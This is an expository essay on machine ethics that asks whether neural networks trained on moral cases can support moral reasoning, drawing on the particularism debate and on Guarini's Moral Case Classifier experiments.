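# Can computational simulation of moral cases support machine moral reasoning?

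## Moral cases, moral reasons and what simulation means

Researchers in machine ethics, a field that combines computer science with moral philosophy, have built programs that take a description of a moral situation and return a judgement on it, a comparison with other situations, or a forecast of what each available act would bring about. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 systems with some ethical theory built into them. Some researchers want machines that do no harm as they take over more decisions, and others hope to learn something about an ethical theory by implementing it. Whether such programs can support moral reasoning by machines depends a good deal on what "case", "reason", "reasoning" and "simulation" mean.

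A moral case describes a situation and an act in it that can be given a verdict, meaning an overall moral judgement such as permissible or impermissible. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave a famous example in her 1971 defence of abortion. Kidnappers knock you unconscious and connect you to a violinist who needs your kidneys to filter his blood. You wake up and learn that he needs you for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson's verdict is that you may disconnect yourself. She compared this case to pregnancy resulting from rape, where one life also depends on another through force, and argued that if you may disconnect yourself from the violinist, a woman may end such a pregnancy.

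The obvious reply to Thomson's argument is that walking away lets the violinist die, while abortion kills. How much this weakens the argument depends on how similar two cases must be for a verdict on one to apply to the other. *Thomson's Argument*, a teaching page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, requires the two acts to be similar in all morally relevant respects, so any moral difference between killing and letting die would defeat the argument. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher who trains neural networks on cases of this sort, holds by contrast that an analogy rests on the overall similarity between the cases and can hold up despite some relevant differences.

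Suppose that Ann and Ben both think you may unplug yourself. Ann thinks so because someone forced the burden on you, and Ben because unplugging only lets the violinist die. A survey of their verdicts would record no disagreement. But they disagree about the forced pregnancy if we assume that abortion is killing, because Ann's reason still applies and Ben's does not. Carla, who holds that nobody has a claim to the use of another person's body, agrees with Ann on both cases and may disagree with her only about a pregnancy that nobody forced. The three differ in their moral reasons. A moral reason is a consideration that counts for or against an act, and other reasons may outweigh it.

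Such shallow agreement can be enough for some purposes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein speaks of "incompletely theorized judgments", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) cites his view that legal argument from precedents can proceed in a pluralist society because people need not agree at every level of their moral thinking. Conversely, two people may both recognise the killing and the imposed burden as reasons in the pregnancy case but reach different verdicts because they weigh them differently.

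### Rules that decide and rules that only count

Philosophers disagree about what sort of rule, if any, connects the facts of a case to its verdict. Guarini reads "killing is wrong" in two ways. As a total standard, it has no exceptions. If Jack killed Jill, it follows that he did wrong, whatever else is true of the case, and Jill also does wrong if she kills Jack in self-defence. As a contributory (or "pro tanto") standard, it means only that killing counts towards an act's being impermissible. Jill's acting in self-defence counts towards permissibility, and her act is permissible if the self-defence outweighs the killing, but the standard does not determine whether it does.

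Contributory standards can be understood in a strong or a weak sense. Let *w*(*f*, *c*) be what feature *f* contributes in case *c*, positive when it counts for the act and negative when it counts against. On the strong conception, *w*(*f*, *c*) is the same number in every case that has the feature, and a verdict is reached by adding the contributions. On the weak conception, which Guarini adopts, the size may vary from case to case but the sign stays the same.

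Other features of the case account for the variation. An enabler is a condition that lets a feature count as a reason, and a disabler stops it from counting, so that *w* drops to zero. For example, if circumstances beyond your control make a promise impossible to keep, breaking it no longer counts against you. An amplifier makes a reason weigh more and an attenuator makes it weigh less, but neither changes its direction. The same condition can amplify in one setting and attenuate in another. Many people think premeditation makes a killing worse, but Guarini suggests that in a just war of self-defence, careful planning may attenuate the wrong because it keeps the killing from getting out of hand. A reason can also be an attenuator. Self-defence counts in favour of Jill's act, and it may also reduce how much the killing counts against it.

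A disabled reason is easy to confuse with an outweighed one because both can lead to the same verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark that would also give offence. If the offence disables the humour, the humour is no reason to make the remark, but if the offence only outweighs it, the humour is still a reason, though not a strong enough one.

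Guarini offers a way of telling the two apart, using a large man stuck in the only exit from a cave. In one version, the people inside can get out only by killing him. In another, they need only wound him gravely, and in a third, they need only ask him to exert himself a little. Suppose all three acts are permissible. Killing him still seems morally closer to wounding him than to asking him to move. This makes sense if the killing and wounding still count against the act but are outweighed by the rescue. If saving everyone instead disabled the killing as a reason against the act, nothing would count against the act in the first version, so it should resemble asking him to move. The argument rests on an intuition about likeness, so it won't persuade someone who lacks that intuition. It does show that the same verdict in all three cases can rest on different arrangements of reasons.

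Some computer models represent cases as points in a similarity space, where the closer two points are, the more alike the system treats those cases. Other programs use case-based reasoning, in which they decide a new case by retrieving earlier decided cases and comparing it with them.

Generalism is the view that moral judgement depends on general moral principles. These principles may be total, stating what to do overall, or contributory, stating what counts for or against an act. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross defended contributory principles but doubted that anyone could usefully formulate exceptionless total ones. Particularism is the view that moral judgement neither has nor needs general moral principles. The best-known argument for it starts from holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all.

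In the notation above, holism allows the sign of *w* to flip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of illegality, which is usually a reason not to do an act but may be a reason to do it when the law interferes in private life and one wants to protest. Whether holism leads to particularism is disputed, because the ways reasons vary might themselves follow rules.

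### Reasoning and classification

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral reasoning describes reasoning as explicit thinking that seeks a well-supported answer to a well-defined question. The reasoner does this responsibly, guided by her own view of her reasons and by the requirements of rationality. Moral reasoning is a kind of practical reasoning. It aims at deciding what to do and, when it succeeds, ends in an intention.

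Case classification is much less demanding because it only requires assigning a verdict to a described case, with or without giving reasons. A table that pairs each description with "permissible" or "impermissible" classifies every case listed in it. Guarini acknowledges that his own network performs low-level classification and does no high-level reasoning or reflection. He writes in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013) that the network on its own cannot explicitly represent reasons or offer them to itself or to others. His earlier chapter, *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), lists ethical classification, reasoning, discourse and action as different things that someone might want a computer to model.

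People also classify without reasoning. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt described people as "dumbfounded" when they hold a moral verdict but cannot defend it. Other studies have found that people's verdicts on hypothetical cases change with the order in which they read them, even among professional philosophers. In an emergency, stopping to reason may be a mistake. So the distinction between classifying and reasoning is not the same as the distinction between machines and people. It is also not perfectly sharp, since the encyclopedia allows for tacit reasoning, which works much like explicit reasoning but without an explicit attempt to reach a well-supported answer. A defender of neural networks could try to argue that they reason tacitly, but she would still have to show, with more than a list of correct verdicts, that something in the network functions as a reason.

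### Three things called simulation

In one sense, a program simulates moral judgement when its output matches people's judgements. Given the violinist case, it would predict how most people answer. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) puts Delphi in this class. Delphi is a language model (a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text) that Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained on people's judgements of everyday situations. According to the paper, Delphi models common ethical intuitions effectively but lacks the deeper competence that ethical reasoning requires.

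Outcome simulation, by contrast, means predicting what would follow from each available act before choosing one. For example, the violinist dies if you unplug yourself, and if you stay he lives and you lose nine months. That forecast contains no moral verdict, so someone has to add a way of ranking the outcomes. Ben, who cares whether a death comes about by killing or by letting die, will also want to know how each outcome would be produced.

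A program may also model other people's minds, for instance what the violinist wants, or how nine months of captivity would feel to you. The philosopher R. M. Hare made this ability central to moral thinking. His ideal reasoner, the "archangel", has enough sympathy to internalise everybody's preferences, and then maximises their satisfaction overall, as a prudent person does with her own. Here too, simulation supplies only the preferences, and Hare's utilitarianism is needed to turn them into a decision.

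The three can work together, since a model of minds could help to forecast how people will react to an act or how they will judge it. But success at one is weak evidence of success at another. A robot that forecasts collisions accurately may be unable to predict a human verdict, and Delphi's agreement with popular opinion does not test its forecasts. Researchers also run populations of artificial agents to see whether ethical behaviour emerges among them. Tolmeijer and colleagues left such work out of their survey, and it has little to do with verdicts on described cases.

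### Three questions

Whether simulating moral cases can support machine moral reasoning comes down to three questions:

1. Can a simulation reproduce human verdicts on moral cases?
2. Can it find and use the reasons behind the verdicts?
3. Can its output settle what an agent should do?

A program can reproduce verdicts without grasping the reasons for them, because different reasons can yield the same verdicts across many cases, as they did for Ann and Carla. It may even rely on something other than a moral reason, such as a turn of phrase that happens to accompany wrongdoing in its training examples. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar worry that existing evaluations of language models concentrate on whether the models match human judgements, and so may be a poor test of the reasoning that real use requires.

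*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, similarly distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the contributors works, mentions the allocation of organ transplants as a decision for which competence should be established first. A program that has been right for the wrong reasons may go wrong in new cases where those reasons and the right ones support different answers.

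More verdicts help narrow down the reasons behind them, but less than one might hope. James Rachels imagined a greedy cousin who finds a boy unconscious in the bath. In one version he turns on the tap and drowns the boy; in the other the water is already running, and he lets the boy drown. Rachels saw no moral difference between the two and took this to undercut the general distinction between killing and letting die. Shelly Kagan objected that this inference commits what he called the "additive fallacy". Factors interact, so one that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a large difference in another. If Kagan is right (and the cave and war examples suggest that interaction is common), even a programmer with a million labelled cases cannot infer reasons from verdicts without prior assumptions about how features combine.

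Finding the reasons does not settle what to do either. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied Paris who had to choose between staying with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, and joining the Free French in England. He knew the main reasons on both sides, but that was not enough to decide between them. The encyclopedia's entry on particularism explains that contributory principles do not help at that point, because they specify what each consideration contributes but not how the contributions balance. Even a correct account of why acts are right may be of little use to someone who has to act. The entry on particularism and generalism makes a comparison with the investor's rule "buy low and sell high", which explains what counts as success but is hopeless as advice on what to buy today. Pekka Väyrynen points out that someone with a normative reason to follow moral principles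 might also have non-moral reasons against following them, which may sometimes be stronger unless moral considerations are overriding.

Another obstacle to moving from verdicts to action is that the verdicts may be wrong. Guarini trained his network to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible and killing for the same purpose as impermissible, and he took no stand on whether those verdicts are right. Someone else could train another network with the label on the killing cases reversed, and neither network's output would be evidence about whether abortion is permissible. A system's failure to match human verdicts is also not decisive evidence that it reasons badly, since a system that weighed reasons well might disagree with most people where they are mistaken.

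## Philosophical argument: can right and wrong be learned from cases without principles?

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, illustrates holism about reasons with a borrowed book. Normally, having borrowed a book is a reason to return it. But if you find out that the book is stolen, having borrowed it no longer gives you a moral reason to return it to the lender. In the notation of the previous section, *w*(borrowed, *c*) is positive in ordinary cases and zero in this one.

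Dancy also argues from reasons outside morality, as Nate Jackson explains in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016). The fact that a place will be nearly empty is sometimes a good reason to go there and sometimes a good reason to stay away. If an object looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but someone who knows her colour vision is inverted may have reason to believe it is blue. Dancy uses the name atomism for the view that a reason always counts in the same direction, and he asks why this should be true only of moral reasons. He concludes that nobody can predict which way a reason will count in a new case from how it counted in others.

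### If right acts follow no pattern

If Dancy is right, it is hard to see how anyone could learn from cases. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith pressed this objection in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start from the way our moral judgements depend on the non-moral facts described to us. We hear that someone broke a promise and think that she did wrong. We then learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we decide that she did right. When we learn that many more people died because she broke it, we return to our first verdict. We can make such judgements about cases that nobody has taught us. But if no pattern in the described facts unites the right acts, how could we have learned to do this from the limited number of cases in our upbringing?

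Suppose that cases differ in only five features, each either present or absent, so that there are 32 possible cases. If verdicts follow no pattern, every assignment of "permissible" and "impermissible" to the 32 cases is equally likely. A learner who knows 31 of the verdicts therefore has no reason to prefer either verdict on the last case.

The objection does not refute holism. Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, treats particularism about reasons and particularism about principles as logically independent, and notes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith reject the view about principles but are prepared to accept the one about reasons. The borrowed book example shows how someone could reject one and accept the other. Having borrowed a book stops being a reason to return it if the book was stolen, and a person can learn that as a general rule.

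A particularist might answer that a pattern exists but purely descriptive language cannot capture it. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, compare reasons with tin openers. Every tin opener is a physical object, but physics has no use for the category. Likewise, the facts that are reasons may form a group that makes no sense in descriptive terms. The comparison is only partly helpful, because tin openers share a function, which gives people a pattern for learning to recognise them. If right acts are alike in being considerate or fair, we still need to know how a learner came to recognise considerateness and fairness in new situations.

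### Moral knowledge without stated rules

Dancy answered in a 1999 paper that artificial neural networks might show how learning without principles is possible. Such a network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and training adjusts these strengths until the outputs are right. The network follows some rules, such as the equation that determines how active each unit becomes, but nobody has to give it a rule about killing or promising.

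In *Rules*, Paul Churchland argues more fully that moral knowledge does not consist of rules. Rules in the literal sense require language. He points out that chimpanzees have none, yet an adult chimpanzee will scold a juvenile for stealing an infant's food and give the food back to the infant. His relative Aunt Betty lost all use of language in a stroke and could no longer understand a rule, but she still comforted crying children and divided pastries fairly among them. He also compares morality with skills like basketball, where a player who had memorised 10,000 rules could not find and apply the relevant one in time to make a pass.

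Churchland proposes instead that the brain stores moral knowledge in the strengths of its connections. He illustrates this with a toy network that recognises emotions in faces. Its 4,096 input cells each connect to all 80 cells of a middle layer, which feed five output cells, one for each emotion. Learning tunes the connections between the first two layers until the network picks out the features that matter, mostly the mouth and eyebrows. He thinks experience builds prototypes of social situations in the same way, and that we understand a new situation by matching it to one of them. For example, a child who sees Johnny trying to take a banana out of the lunch bag next to Michael immediately sees a theft and tells Johnny off. If Michael had stolen the banana from Johnny earlier, the child has matched the scene to the wrong prototype, and more information may shift her to a better one.

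This is good evidence that people can apply moral knowledge without consulting stated rules. It is weaker evidence about learning, since Aunt Betty had learned right from wrong long before her stroke, when she could still talk. It also doesn't answer the objection from Jackson, Pettit and Smith, which concerns patterns, whether or not anyone can put them into words. A prototype of theft is general, since it covers both bananas and bicycles, and Churchland himself describes the brain's background concepts as "always general". If a network can judge new cases because it has learned prototypes, it has learned a pattern without stating it.

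This may be less damaging to particularists than it sounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strongest defensible version of particularism holds that there may be some moral principles, but that the rationality of moral thought doesn't depend on them. The remaining dispute is about how much generality a learner needs, and what kind.

### Three strengths of holism

Guarini addresses this question by distinguishing three versions of holism. Dancy had already separated an extreme version, in which a feature is a reason only in context, from his own moderate version, in which a feature can count for or against an action by default, though other features may reverse or cancel its effect. Guarini splits the extreme version in two and calls the stronger one "ultra holism".

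According to ultra holism, when someone kills to free herself from an imposed burden, the killing and the freedom from the burden make no separate contributions, because killing-to-be-free-of-a-burden counts as one indivisible whole. Guarini objects that this leaves no basis for similarity. We normally judge one case closer to a second than to a third because of the features they share, and if features make no difference, every case is equally far from every other. Three such cases would sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and more cases could be added at equal distances by adding dimensions. A new case would then be no nearer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, so the learner would be a lookup table that returns verdicts only for the cases it has stored.

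In Guarini's narrower sense of extreme holism, the two features can count in different directions within the case, but neither has a direction outside it. He argues that this version fails too. Suppose a learner knows the verdict on a case with features *A* and *B* and on another with *B*, *C* and *D*, and now meets a case with *A* and *D*. To use what she knows, she has to assume that *A* and *D* count the same way they did in the earlier cases. If she may assume this, she is treating those directions as defaults, which is moderate holism. Otherwise she has to store each verdict separately, again like a lookup table.

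However, a learner without default directions doesn't need a lookup table if there is some other pattern to find. Driving on the left, for example, has no default direction as a reason. It counts in an act's favour in Britain and against it in France, and a visitor can learn this from a handful of cases by relying on a rule that combines the side of the road with the country. This doesn't help a particularist much, because the rule is as good a principle as any, but it means that Guarini's argument supports the general demand for a pattern better than it supports his particular proposal about what the pattern is.

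### Default reasons and the cave

Moderate holism, the version Dancy accepts, avoids the objection that it is a lookup table because features have defaults that carry over from case to case. Guarini objects to how Dancy identifies these defaults. According to Dancy's explanation test, a feature's behaviour needs explaining only when it departs from the default. If killing counted in favour of an act, for example, we would want to know why.

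Guarini tries Dancy's test on the case of the man stuck in the mouth of the cave, whom the people inside must kill, gravely wound or merely ask to exert himself. When Guarini suggests that killing the man still counts against the act, even though saving everyone makes it permissible, colleagues often press him to explain why. They want an explanation even though killing counts here as it does by default. Dancy could reply that his test concerns what makes a feature count as it does, not what a particular listener finds puzzling. But then the test is no longer an easy way to tell which features are at their defaults.

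Guarini explains why the killing still counts by comparing the three versions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose saving everyone contributes +10 in each version, wounding contributes −5, and asking contributes 0. The distance between two versions is then the difference between what the harm contributes in each.

| What killing contributes | Distance from killing to wounding | Distance from killing to asking |
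|---|---|---|
| −8: it counts against the act and is outweighed | 3 | 8 |
| 0: the rescue disables it | 5 | 0 |
| +8: the rescue reverses it | 13 | 8 |

Only the first row puts killing closer to wounding than to asking, as most people would. Guarini adds that this ordering governs how we argue. Someone trying to persuade a doubter that the people in the cave may kill the man might start from the version in which they wound him. Guarini calls it "almost perverse" to argue from the version in which they ask him to move.

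A holist has a reply that the numbers do not show. She could say that killing and wounding are alike because each involves a serious harm that would normally count against the act but that the rescue has disabled, whereas asking a man to move involves no such harm. Likeness would then depend partly on how features behave in other cases. Because "would normally count" describes a default, this reply is open to Dancy but not to an extreme holist. Guarini accepts that a moderate holist can also say that the killing still counts against the act, as it does by default, but is outweighed. The cave cases are therefore evidence against the view that an outweighed reason disappears, but not against moderate holism.

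Other philosophers doubt that moderate holism is stable. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that nearly every way of distinguishing default reasons from other reasons is either implausible or too weak to help the particularist avoid a "flat" moral landscape. In such a landscape, any fact could be as good a reason as any other in a suitable setting. One suggestion is that default reasons rest on what we expect in normal circumstances. Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, replies that "normal" here cannot mean "in most cases", so how widely a default holds depends on how the world happens to be. A default that usually fails would mislead a learner who used it to predict a verdict.

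Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge go further and claim that knowing the verdicts in particular cases is enough to ensure that a suitable "default principle" is available, so moral knowledge presupposes principles. If they are right, a moderate holist who claims moral knowledge is already a generalist. *A defense of a particularist research program* (2009) quotes their claim and argues against it.

### Considering a reason on its own

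Defenders of contributory standards use the isolation test to find the direction in which a feature counts. They ask how the feature would count if it were the only relevant consideration. Dancy objects that this question makes no sense. Whether having borrowed a book is a reason to return it depends on whether the book is stolen. If we set aside every other relevant fact, including whether the book is stolen, we cannot say whether the borrowing counts.

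Guarini accepts the objection and changes the test so that we set aside the other reasons for and against the act but keep the enabling and disabling conditions. To find out how borrowing counts, we ignore the fact that the friend needs the book more than its owner does, but we still ask whether the lender had any right to lend it. To find out how killing counts, we set aside any lying or promise-breaking in the case and keep any condition that could stop killing from counting as a reason.

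The modified test works only if we can tell reasons apart from conditions. If one fact both counted as a reason and disabled another reason, we would have to both remove it and keep it. Guarini therefore concludes that, at least to a first approximation, reasons that contribute to a verdict cannot also be enablers or disablers. Reasons may still amplify or attenuate one another.

Dancy's stolen book is a possible counterexample to this restriction. The theft stops the borrowing from being a reason to return the book to the lender, and it also seems to be a reason to return it to the owner. A defender of the test could separate the fact that the lender had no right to lend the book, which disables the reason to return it to him, from the fact that someone else is missing her property, which is a reason to take it to her. This reply works for the book, but it is less clear that it always works,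 and redescribing facts until they fit risks shielding the theory from counterexamples.

Guarini also requires a contributory standard to be "surveyable", meaning short enough for someone to use as a premise when deciding what to do. The list of enablers and disablers has to be surveyable, because without that list we could say only that the feature sometimes counts in a given direction and sometimes doesn't. The list of amplifiers and attenuators may be too long to state, because on his weak conception a standard fixes only the direction of a feature's contribution.

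If all the reasons in a new case point against the act, a learner can infer from their direction alone that it is impermissible. But if they conflict, as they do in the cave, she also needs some idea of how much they weigh. Their weights must therefore vary in a pattern she can learn, even if nobody can write it down.

Computers complicate the idea of surveyability. In a note to *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini calculates that the 200 million lines of code in one version of the Debian operating system would fill about 1,000 volumes, far more than a person could use as a premise. He allows that a machine might make good use of a principle that long. In the later paper, Guarini imagines a mathematical proof that features have strong tendencies to count in certain directions, and that nobody could master moral cases if they didn't, although the exceptions are too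 numerous to state in ordinary language. This would favour generalism because moral competence would depend on general tendencies, but it would also favour particularism because those tendencies could not be stated. He does not claim that morality is like this, but the possibility shows that learning from cases does not have to mean learning without principles.

### How a case can help with another case

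Dancy wants to keep arguing from cases. He discusses the argument that Britain should return the Elgin Marbles to Greece, just as a collector who bought part of an orphan's estate from a dishonest trustee should give it back. An imaginary case like the orphan's is only a sketch, so something in the real case may stop the shared features from counting as they did in the story. And if we already knew that the real case had the same features and no other relevant ones, we would not need the story.

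His solution is that cases remind us of what can matter. A person with much experience, real or imagined, has a checklist of such things, much as years in a garage help a mechanic diagnose a fault. This partly explains why experience helps, without implying that any feature always counts in the same direction. But a learner with only a checklist would not know what to conclude from the features it led her to notice.

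Nate Jackson, who is sympathetic to particularism, thinks reminders also fail to explain how a story can change someone's mind about what matters. In the Bible, the prophet Nathan tells King David about a rich man who takes a poor man's only lamb, and David condemns the man before realising that the story is about himself. Jackson draws on John Dewey's account of imagination to argue that a case can alter the background against which we judge. This plausibly describes David, but a story can also change someone's outlook for the worse.

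### Does an argument from analogy rest on a hidden rule?

On a deductive reading, an analogy does its work through a principle. Guarini (2004), in *A Defence of Non-deductive Reconstructions of Analogical Arguments*, examines Bruce Waller's version of this reading. Applied to Thomson's argument, it runs as follows:

1. We agree that you may disconnect yourself from the violinist.
2. The most plausible reason for this is the "Force Principle": nobody is obliged to sustain a life that became dependent on her through force.
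3. The Force Principle covers pregnancy resulting from rape.
4. So, to be consistent, we must accept that a woman need not sustain such a pregnancy.

Waller says that an analogy reminds us of a principle we already share. Guarini answers with the example of Jack, who hears the Force Principle, rejects it, and changes his mind only after thinking about the violinist. The analogy cannot have reminded Jack of a principle he didn't believe. Guarini has seen students go through the same change. Some come to accept the principle, and others accept the conclusion about pregnancy without endorsing any principle.

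Guarini rejects the suggestion that the Force Principle was at work in Jack's mind without his knowing it, as the rules of grammar are said to be. He argues that we credit speakers with a grammar because it fits the judgements they make, whereas Jack's initial verdict on the pregnancy contradicted the principle. Even if the principle was influencing Jack, it could hardly have been one of his reasons while he sincerely rejected it.

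Guarini also uses an argument by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. Black women sued General Motors, which had hired white women and black men but few black women. The court dismissed the case because the statute listed race and sex as grounds for a claim, but not the two in combination. Yet no court had dismissed white men's claims of reverse discrimination for that reason, although they also combined race and sex. Crenshaw argues that the courts should have treated both kinds of claim alike, but takes no stand on whether they should have heard both or neither. Her readers can therefore accept the comparison without agreeing on the right verdict in either case. A deductivist could still state a rule that race and sex in combination should make the same difference whoever sues, but no verdict follows from that rule and the facts, so it isn't a total standard.

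Guarini's main objection is that analogies vary in strength, while deduction is all or nothing. Guarini (2016) develops this in *Two-wise and Three-wise Similarity, and Non-deductive Analogical Arguments* by varying the violinist case. In one version you must stay connected indefinitely, in another for nine months, and in a third for nine months with the violinist unconscious throughout, so that he cannot invade your privacy. Each version is more like pregnancy than the one before, which makes the argument from analogy stronger. On his non-deductive reading, the premises list the features the two cases share, and how strongly they support the conclusion depends on how those features weigh against the differences.

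He then imagines a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who cite equally many precedents of equal authority. On the deductive reading, each infers a rule from their precedents and applies it to the disputed case. Guarini thinks that, on this reading, their arguments are equally strong even if the prosecutor's precedents differ from the disputed case in several important ways and the defence's hardly differ at all.

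But this assumes that only the number and authority of the precedents affect how well they support a rule, which a deductivist can deny. In the version of the violinist case without a time limit, the verdict might rest on the narrower rule that nobody has to give up her body indefinitely, which doesn't cover pregnancy. That rule can't explain the verdict when the burden lasts only nine months, so the nine-month version gives us more reason to infer the Force Principle. The deductivist can therefore explain why it makes a better argument. Guarini recognises that his opponents may reformulate their reading to allow for degrees of strength, and he leaves his reply for later work.

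So the degrees of strength neither refute nor establish the deductive reading. Anyone can write an exceptionless rule that fits a finite set of verdicts, if only by listing the cases, so a rule can fit an argument even if the person arguing didn't rely on it. The case of Jack is more informative because it concerns what he actually believed.

### Measuring how alike two cases are

If analogies depend on degrees of similarity, there must be a way to measure similarity. Counting every shared feature does not work because, as Guarini (2010) notes, any two people share endlessly many, such as not being identical to one fish, to two fish, and so on. They also differ in endlessly many ways, so only relevant features can matter. The legal theorist Scott Brewer concludes that someone comparing cases is looking for something like a total standard. Guarini thinks that contributory standards can identify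 the relevant features without settling the verdict.

Ian Dove (2016), in his *Commentary on "Two-Wise and Three-Wise Similarity, and Non-Deductive Analogical Arguments"*, broadly agrees with Guarini but doubts that similarity is easy to measure. He cites the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who held that the relevance and importance of features can change rapidly with context and interest. A sceptic can therefore always challenge the weights behind a claim that one case is more like a second than a third. Dove also sees a threat of circularity, because when we say that nine months is closer to the length of a pregnancy than an indefinite period is, "closer" already means "more similar".

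Dove also raises the possibility that similarity judgements could be circular. Someone comparing beers A, B and C with a fourth beer might find A more like it than B is, B more like it than C is, and C more like it than A is, because a different flaw stands out in each comparison. Dove considers this very unlikely for moral cases, but it would be a problem for a similarity space. If A is closer to a fixed point than B, and B is closer than C, then A must be closer than C. No single arrangement of points could therefore represent such judgements, and the distances would have to change with the comparison.

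None of these difficulties removes the need for a pattern. A child or a program that judges new cases better than chance must rely on some regularity that connects them with the old ones. We can know by argument alone that there is such a regularity, but not which one it is. Suppose a program has learned from many variations on the violinist case and judges further ones correctly. It may have learned that an imposed burden counts in favour of walking away, or only that the permissible cases in its training tended to mention hospitals. To find out, someone has to examine how the program represents the cases, or test it on imposed burdens outside hospitals and on hospital cases without one.

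## Small neural networks trained to classify moral cases

Guarini has built small neural networks that learn to classify moral cases, partly to test Dancy's suggestion that such networks could learn right from wrong without principles. His aim in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* is to understand how humans reason about ethics rather than to build machines for practical use. His networks are too simple to give moral advice, but they are small enough for him to examine after training to investigate which features of a case produced the verdict.

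### The first experiments

In 2006, Guarini described a neural network trained on 22 moral cases. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) gives examples in which Jack kills Jill. The act counts as permissible if it saves innocent lives, but not if he makes lots of money. The network classified another 38 cases fairly well, but it was sensitive to its training cases. It could become biased for or against Jack or Jill unless both did exactly the same permissible and impermissible things in those cases.

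The network had learned a pattern unrelated to morality. Matching the cases removes this pattern, but the programmer must already know that names don't matter. Wallach leaves open whether larger sets of cases would remove such biases.

Guarini also considered how a classifier might revise its verdicts. People often revise theirs by comparing contrast cases, which are alike except in one respect. Rachels's two stories about the greedy cousin are an example. Someone who condemns the cousin for drowning the boy but excuses him for letting the boy drown has to ask whether the difference between killing and letting die justifies the different verdicts. If it doesn't, she has to decide which verdict to give up.

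Guarini's 2006 network could not revise the label on a case itself; a programmer would have to change the label and train the network again. In *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, Pontier and Hoorn (2012) attribute this to the network's lack of reflection and explicit representation. They report Guarini's conclusion that casuistry, which decides new cases by their similarity to agreed ones, is not sufficient on its own. According to Wallach, the network also could not derive a principle or give a rationale for its verdicts, and Guarini thinks more developed artificial moral agents will have to do so.

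In 2005, Guarini concluded that particularism may have some legitimate insights but may underestimate the importance of certain kinds of moral principles. The network's failure to revise its verdicts only weakly supports this conclusion. The failure shows that a reasoner needs more than a classifier, but the missing part might be an ability to notice and discuss differences between cases rather than a set of principles.

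### How the Moral Case Classifier works

Guarini's later network, the Moral Case Classifier, has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and 1 output unit. Guarini analyses it in a 2013 article in the journal *Topoi*. In every case, either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, and the description may add motives and consequences. The two people, two acts, six motives and eight consequences each have their own vector, a list of numbers that sets the values of the input units. Guarini gives these sample cases, with 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible:

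| Case | Desired output |
|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack to make money | −1 |
| Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge | −1 |
| Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and this saves the lives of many innocents | 1 |

The network takes in a case one phrase at a time. In the first example, the hidden units compute their values from the vector for "Jill", and the context units copy those values. The hidden units then combine the copy with the vector for "kills", and so on until the description ends. The context units therefore serve as a working memory. Without them, the last phrase alone would determine the output, so any case ending in "to make money" would get the same verdict, whatever Jill did.

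This design is called a simple recurrent network. In symbols, if *x*ₜ is the vector for phrase number *t*, the hidden values *h*ₜ and the output *y*ₜ are

*h*ₜ = *f*(*Wx*ₜ + *Uh*ₜ₋₁) and *y*ₜ = *g*(*v* · *h*ₜ).

*W*, *U* and *v* contain the strengths of the connections, and *f* and *g* keep the results within a fixed range.

Guarini trained the networks in two ways. In straight training, the desired output stays at 0 until the network has received the whole case. In subcase training, the network learns to classify the case while still receiving it. For example, the desired output might be −1 after "Jill kills Jack" and change to 1 after "in self-defence". Subcase training was always faster, and it trained some networks that straight training could not.

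A likely reason is that straight training gives the network no information about the verdict until the last phrase, when an error could have come from any earlier phrase. Subcase training corrects the network along the way. It also breaks a complicated case into simpler ones, so the network can learn how killing affects the verdict before it has to learn how self-defence changes that verdict.

Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. The 59 are a very small sample of the 65,536 descriptions the phrases would yield if motives and consequences could combine freely. In 66 of the test cases, someone gains freedom from an imposed burden, by killing in half of them and by allowing a death in the other half. The network classified all 66 as Guarini's training verdicts would suggest. This is good evidence that the network generalises to new combinations of familiar phrases,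 but these cases don't test it on unfamiliar phrases.

A network that takes in a case phrase by phrase may also give a different verdict when the order of the phrases changes. *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence* (Guarini and Benko, 2016) compared two moral classifiers and found that the one subject to order effects learned better and tolerated noise better. This supports Guarini and Benko's suggestion that the mechanisms behind some undesirable order effects might also have very desirable effects. It does not make the order effects more reasonable, because whether Jill's act is permissible should not depend on whether its motive or its consequence is mentioned first.

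### Cases as points in a space

After the network has processed a whole case, each of its 24 hidden units has a value. These 24 numbers locate the case as a point in a 24-dimensional space, called the network's similarity space, just as two numbers locate a town on a map. Guarini could not get the network to train reliably with fewer hidden units, so he had to find a way to visualize a space with too many dimensions to picture directly.

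He used principal component analysis, which rotates the axes of the space to order them by how much the points vary along each one. The first principal component is the direction in which the points vary most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. If the points formed a long, flat cloud, the first component would run along its length and the second across its width.

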